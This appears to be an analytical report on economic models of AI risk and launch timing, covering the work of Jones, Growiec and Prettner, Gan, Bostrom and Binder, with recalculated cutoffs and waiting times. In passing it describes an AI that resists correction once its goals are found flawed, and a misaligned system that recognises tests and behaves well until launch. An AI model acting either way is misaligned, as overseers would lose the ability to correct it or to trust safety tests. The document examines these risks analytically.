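| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff by only about two percentage points, while halving mortality raises it by 24. Most of the case for taking a large risk therefore rests on medical progress, so it matters how much of that progress would happen without AGI.

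### How the baseline changes the 29%

Jones assumes that mortality stays at 1% a year without AI. His formula makes it easy to try other baselines. With γ = 2, the value of a future with growth g and mortality m is

7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g).

The 0.01 is the discount rate minus the birth rate. The first term is the value the future would have if everyone were already at the ceiling of well-being, and the second subtracts the well-being people miss while they are below it.

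With AI, m is 0.005 and g is 0.10, so A is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458.0. Jones's baseline is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458.0 = 29.0%.

The following calculations use Jones's formula but don't appear in his paper. Suppose human institutions, helped by narrow AI, would achieve half of the reduction in mortality without AGI. Then m is 0.0075 in the baseline, B is 7/0.0175 − 1/0.0375 = 373.3, and the cutoff falls to 1 − 373.3/458.0, or about 18.5%. If they would achieve the whole reduction, B is 7/0.015 − 1/0.035 = 438.1 and the cutoff is about 4.3%. That is slightly lower than the 4.9% for growth alone in Jones's table, because people who live longer have more time to grow rich without AGI.

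| Growth without AI | Yearly mortality without AI | Value of the baseline (B) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 325.0 | 29.0% |
| 4% | 1% | 333.3 | 27.2% |
| 2% | 0.75% | 373.3 | 18.5% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 438.1 | 4.3% |
| 4% | 0.5% | 448.5 | 2.1% |

In the baseline, doubling growth hardly changes the first cutoff, but halving mortality removes most of it. Under Jones's assumptions, the case for AGI therefore depends less on whether institutions can keep the economy growing than on whether they can cure the diseases of old age.

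Institutions might also make the same medical progress later. If mortality stayed at 1% for 20 years and then fell to 0.5%, the baseline would be worth about 402. The cutoff would fall from the original 29% to about 12%, even though AI would still deliver longer lives two decades sooner.

An average life of 200 years is a very generous assumption for either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast average lives of 95 years against 85, and Karger and colleagues' economists forecast growth of 3.5% against 2.5%. With these growth rates and yearly mortality of 1/95 and 1/85, the formula gives A = 323.0 and B = 300.2, so the cutoff is about 7%. The experts put the risk of a catastrophe that most people might survive at 10%, which makes the decision close. These forecasts don't support accepting a risk of 29%.

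### How population enters the calculation

Jones adds up the well-being of everyone alive, so longer lives count partly because they make the population larger. This population effect matters more when the planner discounts the future less. Jones lowers the difference between the discount rate and the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because the planner has a more valuable future to lose. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%.

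The jump occurs because AI lowers the effective discount rate. Adding mortality to −0.45% gives a rate of 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so a permanent stream of well-being is worth eleven times as much with AI. Deaths fall while the birth rate stays the same, and the extra people have children of their own. If the same number of people were born every year regardless, doubling their lifespans would only double the population, and Jones calculates that the cutoff without discounting would be 50%. The figure above 90% therefore comes more from unlimited population growth than from the value of a longer life.

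harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post from Splitting Infinity, lets AI raise population growth directly. If AI raised it from 1% to 2% a year, the planner would accept a risk of 52%, compared with 30% in the original model. With even faster population growth, the cutoff could approach 100%. To prevent this, the post gives additional people diminishing value, just as Jones does with additional consumption. If value depends on the logarithm of population, the cutoff falls to 36%, and with a more sharply curved function it falls to 8%.

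These lower figures need care because the logarithm of a population depends on the unit of counting. If today's population counts as 1, its logarithm is zero, as if the people now alive had no value. The choice of unit wouldn't matter if the planner were only ranking outcomes, but it matters here because the cutoff depends on comparing each future's value with that of extinction, which is fixed at zero.

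harsimony also asks what happens if a society applies such a cutoff more than once. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects AI to advance in stages. If each of five advances carried a 29% risk and looked just worthwhile on its own, the chance of surviving all five would be 0.71^5, or 18%. A planner who can foresee the later gambles should include them when judging the first.

### A planner who almost always refuses

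Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion. They consider transformative AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people. They think it can cause explosive growth only if it also takes over the important decisions, since slow human managers and politicians would otherwise hold the economy back. Consumption would then grow much faster if the AI had the right goals, but everyone would die if it didn't.

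In the paper's main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. The planner accepts at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction (one line of the paper misprints this as 0.0028%). This limit falls to about 0.001% with γ = 2 and rises to 45% with log utility.

The danger could also come later. An AI might start with good goals but resist correction when people discovered that they were flawed or out of date. If extinction were certain at some date, the planner would accept AI only if that date was at least 196 years away. This agrees closely with the 0.28% limit because, at a discount rate of 3%, the years after that date make up about 0.28% of the future's value. If the yearly danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never build transformative AI.

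These limits are so strict largely because of the level of consumption at which the paper assumes life has no value. Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, in line with what people pay to reduce small risks of death. Growiec and Prettner set well-being at zero when consumption falls to subsistence, and their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or some $17 million for someone who consumes $40,000 a year. With γ = 2, it is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, which is far more than people's own choices about safety imply.

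Putting Jones's value of 6 into the same calculation raises the limit to about 16% for γ = 1.5 and about 8% for γ = 2. These figures are still far below the 45% for log utility, so the paper's qualitative point still holds. But 0.28% is too low to use as an estimate of the risk ordinary people would accept.

### Where the risk comes from

Made-up risks are enough to show how the model's answer depends on them, but using the answer requires real ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) takes a much higher risk from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In its example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. The 75% is also a judgement rather than a measurement, but if that outcome were as bad as extinction, no planner in Jones's table with γ of 2 or 3 would go ahead.

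Gan distinguishes the danger that accumulates each month a capable system is in use from the danger that comes with each step to a more capable system. Jones's simple model has only the first kind, and his second model has a single step. Going more slowly means more months of exposure but the same number of steps, so it makes people safer only if they use the time to learn how to control the systems.

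Gan simulates a company that first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then develops AI along the original path. Its computing power has grown by then, so development takes a smaller share and much of the safety work can continue. This lowers the risk from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. The result depends on safety research being productive enough, which nobody has measured. An 8% risk would be acceptable under Jones's baseline, where the cutoff is 29%, but not if institutions could halve mortality on their own, which would lower the cutoff to 4.3%.

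Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out waiting and safety research. Houlden modeled a six-month pause that would lower the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming that AI would bring 30% growth. The pause raised the value of the future by up to 3.27%, but often reduced it slightly by postponing growth. It was worthwhile only when γ was low and either the planner had a low discount rate or the risk fell to 0.9%.

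Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause would reduce a 1% risk to about 0.6%. The original results suggested that even then a planner with a high γ should not pause. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had found choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. Pausing is the best choice in more cases after the correction, so the original table is poor evidence against waiting.

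### Who takes the gamble

Jones's planner weighs everyone's gains and losses, but a few executives or political leaders may make the actual decision. Like Jones, Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people tolerate more risk than most, and they add that competition may make these decision-makers feel they have no choice.

If rich founders care only about their own consumption and have a γ of 2, they should be unusually cautious. Someone who consumes ten times the American average has a well-being of 6.9 out of a possible 7, and should refuse infinite wealth if it carries more than about a 1.4% risk of death. A rich founder who accepts a higher risk must have a lower γ or other reasons, such as fame, a wish to help others, or the belief that a rival would build AI anyway. Jones's model can't be used to assess the last of these reasons, because it doesn't include rivals.

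*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), also by Growiec and Prettner, argues that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains that a higher risk makes people more impatient, so they invest less in projects that would reduce it. For example, if the risk of extinction were 5% a year, humanity would have only a 36% chance of surviving to benefit from a safety project that took 20 years. A planner who valued the project for lowering the risk could still find it worthwhile, but private investors might not.

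### Is extinction the same as many separate deaths?

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, so someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer either. But if 10% of people die, the survivors can still have children, while extinction rules out any future generations. Jones notes that many people think the two risks should not count equally, which could lower the cutoffs.

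Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for this intuition. A family or a population can protect itself against individual deaths by having more children, but not against a disaster that kills everyone. Natural selection should therefore have made people more averse to shared risks than to separate ones of the same size. This may explain the intuition, but it does not show that the intuition is morally right. Even so, a planner who acts for the public has some reason to respect it.

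The equivalence matters most for the 29% cutoff, because that figure depends on accepting a risk of extinction in return for fewer separate deaths. If the planner thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, by half the value of successful AI, the bad outcome has a value of −229 and the cutoff falls to (458 − 325)/(458 + 229), or about 19%. On the same assumption, the cutoff for the case where institutions could halve mortality without AGI falls from 4.3% to about 2.9%.

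## Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In Jones's model, most of the case for taking a large risk came from longer lives. Bostrom makes longer lives the focus of his 2026 working paper, where he asks when to launch superintelligence so that people already alive get as much life as possible. He takes a person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation that a heart patient needs, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of AI often do. The patient can wait for a more skilful surgeon but may die of the disease in the meantime. Most of the paper is about how long to wait.

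### Forty years against 1,400

Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average living person another 40 years. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching now is better than never launching if

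(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which means a risk p below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At that risk only 3% of the probability is left for success, but 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than people have now.

The cutoff falls quickly if success adds fewer years of life. If people gained only 20 years and lived another 60, it would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. A higher quality of life can make up for this. If each of those 60 years were twice as good as a year today, the cutoff would be 67%, and if each were ten times as good, it would be 93%.

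Discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that even a high risk can leave people with a longer life expectancy. He also advised readers not to dwell on the exact numbers, which is sensible advice that applies to the 97% as well.

### When to stop waiting

If safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous every year, people can wait for a better chance of success, though some of them will die while they wait.

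Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 the rate after a successful one, so that m0 is 1/40 (2.5%) and m1 is 1/1,400 (0.07%). Let p be the current risk of catastrophe and s the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it. A successful launch is worth 1/m1 years of life to each person who reaches it. Waiting another year has three effects on an average person:

- The risk falls by s × p, which is worth s × p/m1 years.
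- The person gets one more year of ordinary life before the gamble.
- The person has a probability m0 of dying before the launch, and so loses m0 × (1 − p)/m1 years.

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. The year's safety progress is worth 0.10 × 0.50 × 1,400 = 70 years of life, and deaths during the year cost 0.025 × 0.50 × 1,400 = 17.5 years, so waiting is clearly better. As the risk falls, there is less of it left to remove and dying before the launch means missing a better chance. Setting the gains equal to the loss and multiplying by m1 gives

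s × p + m1 = m0 × (1 − p),

so people should launch when the risk has fallen to

p = (m0 − m1)/(s + m0).

With s at 10%, the risk threshold for launching is 0.0243/0.125, or 19.4%. A risk that starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year reaches that level after ln(0.5/0.194)/0.1 years, or about 9.5 years. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900, even though 21% of people die before the launch.

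If ordinary medicine halved m0 to 1.25%, people should wait until the risk fell to 10.5%, which would take about 15.6 years. The better human institutions are at keeping people alive, the longer it makes sense to wait and the safer the launch.

These waiting times were recalculated and do not appear in Bostrom's paper, but his appendix contains the same rule, solved for the launch date. He treats 10% annual progress as a fall of exactly one tenth by the end of each year, which is slightly faster than a continuous rate of 10%. His version gives 9.4 years instead of 9.5, and would give 15.3 instead of 15.6.

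How long to wait also depends on the speed of safety research. For a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom's waiting times and the risks his rule implies at launch are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little in one case and soon achieves enough in the other. The longest waits come from a high starting risk and slow but steady progress. With a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years. (Bostrom's table has 14.3 years, a slip that a reader spotted.)

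The table also implies that when safety research is slow, the rule allows a launch at a much higher risk, because further delay would gain little. A laboratory that neglected safety could therefore use its own lack of progress as an argument for launching.

### The death rate is too high

A problem with m0 makes waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years but far too many early deaths. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, that rate would mean more than 200 million deaths in the first year. By Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the true number is about 62 million, or 0.75% of the population. Most deaths occur in old age, which is decades away for most people alive today.

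The timing rule depends on the death rate around the launch date. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so 1% a year is a reasonable figure for the next two decades. At that rate, the rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to 8%, which takes about 18 years from a starting risk of 50%. Correcting the death rate nearly doubles the wait, even if medicine makes no further progress.

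### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom next adds three refinements, one on top of another. The waiting times below are his, and the cutoffs and some of the launch risks follow from his formulas. The starting risk is again 50%, falling by 10% a year:

| Model | Cutoff for launching now rather than never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
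| Future years discounted at 3% | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch also twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting lowers the headline figure the most. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18, so the cutoff is 1 − 18/33, or about 44%. The distant centuries that seemed to justify almost any gamble count for very little. The waiting time hardly changes, because it depends mainly on how fast the risk falls compared with how fast people die.

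The better life would be after the launch, the earlier the optimal launch date, because waiting delays that improvement. This can reverse the effect of impatience. If life after the launch is only longer, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the optimal wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If it is also twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

The prospect of a better future justifies launching earlier only up to a point. In the model, with the 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, people should not launch at a risk above 34%, however good life would be afterwards. A better future increases both the value of success and the loss from failure, so even an almost infinite benefit does not by itself justify launching today.

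The diminishing value of extra years of life pushes the launch date back again. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom therefore lets the value of a lifetime grow with its length to the power of 0.74, a typical result in studies by health economists. Doubling a life then multiplies its value by 1.67, so an even chance of a double life is worth only 0.835 of the life one already has. This is fairly mild caution, and the studies could hardly have included people who expected to live for a thousand years.

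### Once the system exists

The model so far assumes that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up after a system capable of superintelligence is built but before it is widely released. Researchers could then examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. He calls this a "safety windfall" and expects it to run out as researchers solve the easier problems.

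Bostrom's illustrative scenarios begin with 3.6 months of progress at a rate that would remove 70% of the risk in a year. The annual rate then falls to 25% for a year, to 5% or 10% for five years, and to 2% after that. A risk of 50% falls to 35% in the first 3.6 months, to 26% after 1.3 years and, if the five-year rate is 5%, to 20% after 6.3 years. If the system existed today, the best pause in this case would be 1.3 years. Five more years would remove only another six percentage points of risk, which isn't enough to make up for the deaths and postponed benefits during that time. From a starting risk of 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years.

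Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the most valuable safety research can only be done once the system exists, it can make sense to build the system faster and then pause before launching it. In one scenario, the system is ten years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then. If people could build the system immediately, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years before launch.

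That plan accepts a risk of 26%, while keeping to the ordinary schedule and then pausing for 1.3 years would reduce the risk to 16%. At Bostrom's death rate, and without discounting, 72% of people would live to see a successful launch if developers hurried and 64% if they did not. At a more realistic death rate of 1%, the figures are 73% and 75%, so hurrying is slightly worse. Discounting and better lives after the launch could still make hurrying the better choice, but the argument for it is much weaker than it looks.

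Gan finds that an early pause usually helps more than a late one. In Gan's 18-month takeoff scenario, a one-month pause at the start raises the chance of keeping control from 25% to about 28%. If the developer also moves its research computers to safety work, the chance rises to about 32%. An ordinary pause does more harm than good from about the sixteenth month, because by then the existing system is already dangerous to keep running and few steps remain that new knowledge could make safer.

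Gan notes that the order can reverse if stronger models make later safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects. The disagreement therefore depends on how much more researchers can learn from the finished system than from its predecessors, and whether they can study it without exposing everyone to it. Bostrom's rates for the windfall are assumptions, and nobody can measure them before such a system exists.

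Around this time, systems just short of superintelligence might also help people make biological weapons or start wars. If that doubled the death rate in the scenario that starts today, then with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause would fall from 6.3 to 2.6 years.

### Testing before launch

A fixed launch date makes less sense if people can find out how dangerous the system is, so Bostrom adds tests to the model. The starting risk is unknown and is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers run a new test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time.

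Before any testing, the estimated risk is 50%, the average of the seven possible risks. One good test result at the outset would lower the estimate to about 20%, because the most dangerous systems would probably have failed. A bad result would raise it to about 80%. Developers could launch early after a run of good results and keep working after bad ones.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch, and it can lower or raise the risk. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it cuts the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. By Bostrom's measure, people are better off in both cases because they wait longer where the danger is greater.

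The model's weak point is its assumption that dangerous systems tend to fail tests. A misaligned system might recognise a test and behave well until the launch. A series of good results would then make developers more confident without making anyone safer. Bostrom himself says that tests are valuable only if those in charge are willing to act on the results.

### People with less time to wait

The best launch date varies from person to person. In the simple model with a 50% risk falling at 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait 13 years, while someone who expects to live only another ten should want to launch within a month or so. People who are poor or in pain should also prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose from a failure and more to gain from a success.

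Many moral theories give extra weight to the worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor would count for more. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

But the best launch date depends on who counts as badly off. If a person who has reached 70 has had a full life, the young have the stronger claim. Extra centuries would then be worth little and an early launch would threaten the people who deserve most protection, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom replies that long lives seem less valuable now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of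 a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that very old people still value their time, but the patients were asked about months, and the model is about centuries.

People also care about each other. A grandmother who would benefit from an early launch might want a later one for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom points out that younger people also love their parents and grandparents, and thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

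### How much depends on the 1,400 years

In the basic model, superintelligence will certainly bring very long lives if it doesn't kill everyone, and nothing else ever will. One can relax these two assumptions separately, and the second matters more.

Suppose a successful superintelligence had only a 10% chance of stopping ageing, and otherwise left people with their 40 years. Success would be worth 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the cutoff would still be 77%. The cutoff stays high because even a 10% chance of 1,400 years is worth 140 years, more than the 40 people already have. The best wait from a starting risk of 50% would be about 12 years. If success instead brought exactly 20 extra years, the best wait would be about 20 years.

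If the treatment works but only a tenth of people receive it, the sum is the same and the average still looks excellent, but the other nine-tenths have risked their lives for nothing. Several forum critics doubted that everyone would share in the benefits. Others pointed out that failure could be worse than death, for instance if a few people used superintelligence to enslave everyone else. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of life is good, the cutoff would be (1,400 − 40)/(1,400 + 1,400), or 49%.

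Now suppose that superintelligence would certainly stop ageing, but that ordinary medicine would do so too, only later. People who live long enough would then get their 1,400 years without taking the gamble. Extending Bostrom's model in this way gives:

| Years until ordinary medicine stops ageing | Life expectancy without superintelligence | Cutoff for launching now rather than never |
|---|---|---|
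| Never | 40 years | 97% |
| 100 | 152 years | 89% |
| 50 | 430 years | 69% |
| 30 | 682 years | 51% |
| 20 | 865 years | 38% |

These cutoffs use Bostrom's high death rate. With a realistic rate, more people would live to see the treatment and the cutoffs would be lower. Even so, launching after the best wait of 9.5 years gives a life expectancy of about 900 years. That is better than relying on medicine unless medicine succeeds within about 18 years. An advocate of building can therefore accept much of this argument and still want superintelligence fairly soon, but the argument does remove most of the case for accepting a risk of 80 or 90%.

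Bostrom recognises how much the baseline matters. He calculates what would happen if the death rate dropped to 1/1,400 when the system became available but before its launch. In the scenario that starts today, with an 80% risk and the 3% discount rate, the best pause lengthens from 6.3 to 18 years, and with a 1.5% discount rate it is 34 years. A forum critic complained that Bostrom modelled safety progress in great detail but never estimated how likely the medical progress this would require was. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but had been slow so far.

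Bostrom doubts that a sudden medical breakthrough will come before the launch, partly because clinical trials take a long time. Yet in his model, the death rate falls immediately after a successful launch, as though trials took no time. Adding a 20-year delay between the launch and the treatments would lower the cutoff only from 97% to 95%, because survivors would still have most of the 1,400 years ahead of them.

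Whatever one thinks of the 1,400-year figure, the model shows that the calculation should include the danger of waiting, and that rapid safety progress is worth waiting for even if the potential benefit is enormous. Risks close to certainty are acceptable in the model because it assumes that superintelligence is the only way for people to get very long lives.

### What people would choose

Haggstrom, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his views about AI, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people don't want what the model assumes they want. He thinks that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

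He offers no survey to support his guess, but Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the forum discussion. Kulveit wrote that people care about things that years of life don't capture, such as wanting the world not to end or wanting to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that he would not defend his person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be one part of a more plausible moral outlook, and that it was worth working out what each part implied. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now, and that a wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

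Someone who places no value on living much longer can still use Bostrom's formulas. If superintelligence doubled the quality of life without extending it, the cutoff would be 50%, and the best wait in the standard example would be about 16 years.

Haggstrom objects to the defence that these are merely calculations. He calls it a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The criticism is partly fair. Bostrom says that the analysis supports no particular policy, but he also states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and "swift to harbor" sounds very much like advice.

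A small change in people's preferences can also move the best launch date by years. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Launching a decade after the selfish optimum therefore reduces each person's life expectancy relatively little, but the delay matters a great deal to anyone who also cares about humanity's survival.

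### A certain death for most people

Another forum critic focused on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under a deal that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each, people would live another 42 years on average. That is the same average as for a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone another 1,400 years. Nearly everybody would find the deal monstrous. The critic argued that the gamble was even worse, since the survivors of the deal could at least have children, and concluded that nobody who rejects the deal should accept the gamble.

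Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise even at a 97% risk, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are the same. The lottery would also leave some people dead and others living for centuries, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

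These are fair points about the 97%, but the critic noted that launching at a high risk can also be optimal in Bostrom's timing model. If the risk starts at 50% and safety progress is 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%. Killing a third of humanity to give everyone else very long lives would also be monstrous. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is a weaker defense than it seems, because somebody has to decide to launch the system, knowing the risk.

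The strongest reply may be that surgeons take comparable risks with patients every day, and we don't call it murder when an operation fails. But those patients have agreed to the operation, and each risks only their own life.

### Could the benefits wait?

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the choice between building such AI now and never building it "a false dichotomy". They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but they want to take the time to do it properly. They answer the argument that delay would let sick people die by saying that a misaligned superintelligence would kill those people too. In the meantime, they say, people can keep looking for cures through medical research and narrow AI, and those who die too soon could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine will revive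 them.

Bostrom's timing model allows for delay, and it supports much of what Yudkowsky and Soares propose. They think a catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. With a starting risk of 99% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait in the simple model is 15.9 years. If progress is only 0.1% a year, the best wait is 58 years, and if there is no progress, it is best never to launch. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and the other two is about how dangerous superintelligence is and how quickly research can make it safer.

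Brain preservation would also justify a longer wait, because a death before the launch might not be final. If everyone used it and it had a 50% chance of working, the best wait in the standard example would rise from 9.5 to about 18 years. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but almost nobody signs up, and he considers the social obstacles formidable. So preservation does little for the average person, though it gives those who most want to live for centuries an alternative to risking everyone else's life.

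The reply that benefits can wait assumes that AI development could restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably become an AI winter, a long period with little investment or progress. On this view, huge investment is driving AI progress, and investors will be hard to bring back once they lose confidence. Only cheaper computers would then still drive progress.

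This is a serious worry for anyone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions. In the standard example, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting 9.5 years gives about 900. The two choices would be equally good if the wait had a 23% chance of becoming a permanent halt, which would leave everyone with 40 years of life. But an AI winter need not be permanent. Interest in AI has recovered from past collapses, and cheaper computers would eventually let someone try again with less money. If the winter only added ten years to the wait, and safety research continued at the same pace, life expectancy would still be about 820 years, well above the 700 from launching at once.

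## Counting future generations

Bostrom's 2026 model counts only people already alive. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* counted everyone who might ever live and reached a much more cautious conclusion.

He first estimated how many possible lives are lost by delaying the settlement of other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. A century lasts about 3 billion seconds, so if people live for about a century, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives. He then made a second estimate, for human minds simulated on computers. If each star could power 10^42 operations per second and each mind needs 10^17, every century of delay loses 10^38 lives.

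Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, even though this argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people could delay settling them by only years or decades. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the future, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Galaxies last longer than that, so Bostrom considers a one-point reduction in existential risk worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

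This comparison doesn't depend on whether the future includes simulated minds, because the number of people per star cancels out, but it does assume that the distant future gets full weight. With a discount rate of 1%, each year of delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year instead of 10 million. In Jones's model, however, a low discount rate can favour the gamble over caution if AI extends life.

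Bostrom's comparison also leaves out the chance that something else destroys humanity during the delay.

### Waiting in a dangerous world

In 2021 Damon Binder published a simple model that includes this danger. In the model, the only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and achieves its potential. An aligned superintelligence removes all other threats, and an unaligned one kills everyone.

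Let r be the risk from launching the AI, s the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it, and b the yearly background risk of extinction. Waiting a year adds s × r to the chance of a successful launch. But there is a probability b that humanity dies out first, which forfeits a chance of success of 1 − r. Waiting is therefore better as long as

s × r > b × (1 − r),

and people should launch when the risk has fallen to

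r = b/(s + b).

This is almost the same as Bostrom's rule for living people, with the extinction of humanity in place of one person's death.

If b is 0.1% and s is 10%, people should wait until the risk is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Starting from a 50% risk, that takes ln(0.5/0.0099)/0.1, or about 39 years. Binder uses 0.1% and 10% as an example. This report chose the 50% starting risk and used his formula to calculate the 39 years and the following table, none of which appear in his work.

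| Background risk per year | Best wait | AI risk at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 62 years | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 39 years | 1% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 24 years | 5% | 85% |
| 1% | 17 years | 9% | 77% |

Launching at once would give a 50% chance of success in every row. For comparison, in the simplest version of Bostrom's calculation for living people, the best choice is to wait 9.5 years and launch with a 19% risk of failure.

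Binder points out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that fears nuclear war might put the yearly chance of its own destruction at 1%. It would then launch AGI once the risk fell to 9%, although humanity should wait until it falls to 1%. Publishing a safety technique could backfire by making AGI safe enough for that government to launch but still too risky for everyone else. But if the risk is falling steadily anyway, the government would soon launch even without the technique.

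### Can institutions keep the background risk low?

Most estimates of extinction from nuclear weapons and pandemics come to less than 0.1% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the nuclear forecasts from its 2022 tournament, and Bridget Williams compares the tournament's pandemic forecasts with earlier ones, including those in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. The last two columns below add the two dangers, spread them evenly over the period, and apply Binder's rule to an AI risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year:

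| Source | Nuclear | Pandemic | Both, per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.012% | 0.001% | 84 years |
| Specialists in each danger, by 2100 | 0.55% | 1.01% | 0.02% | 55 years |
| Ord, by 2120 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.03% | 50 years |

These figures are very rough. Only 13 nuclear specialists and seven pandemic specialists answered, and Ord's estimates include a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. He warned, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, that his numbers were meant only to "show the right order of magnitude". The forecasters also didn't assume a world without AGI, so some may have been thinking of pandemics that AI helped to start or stop.

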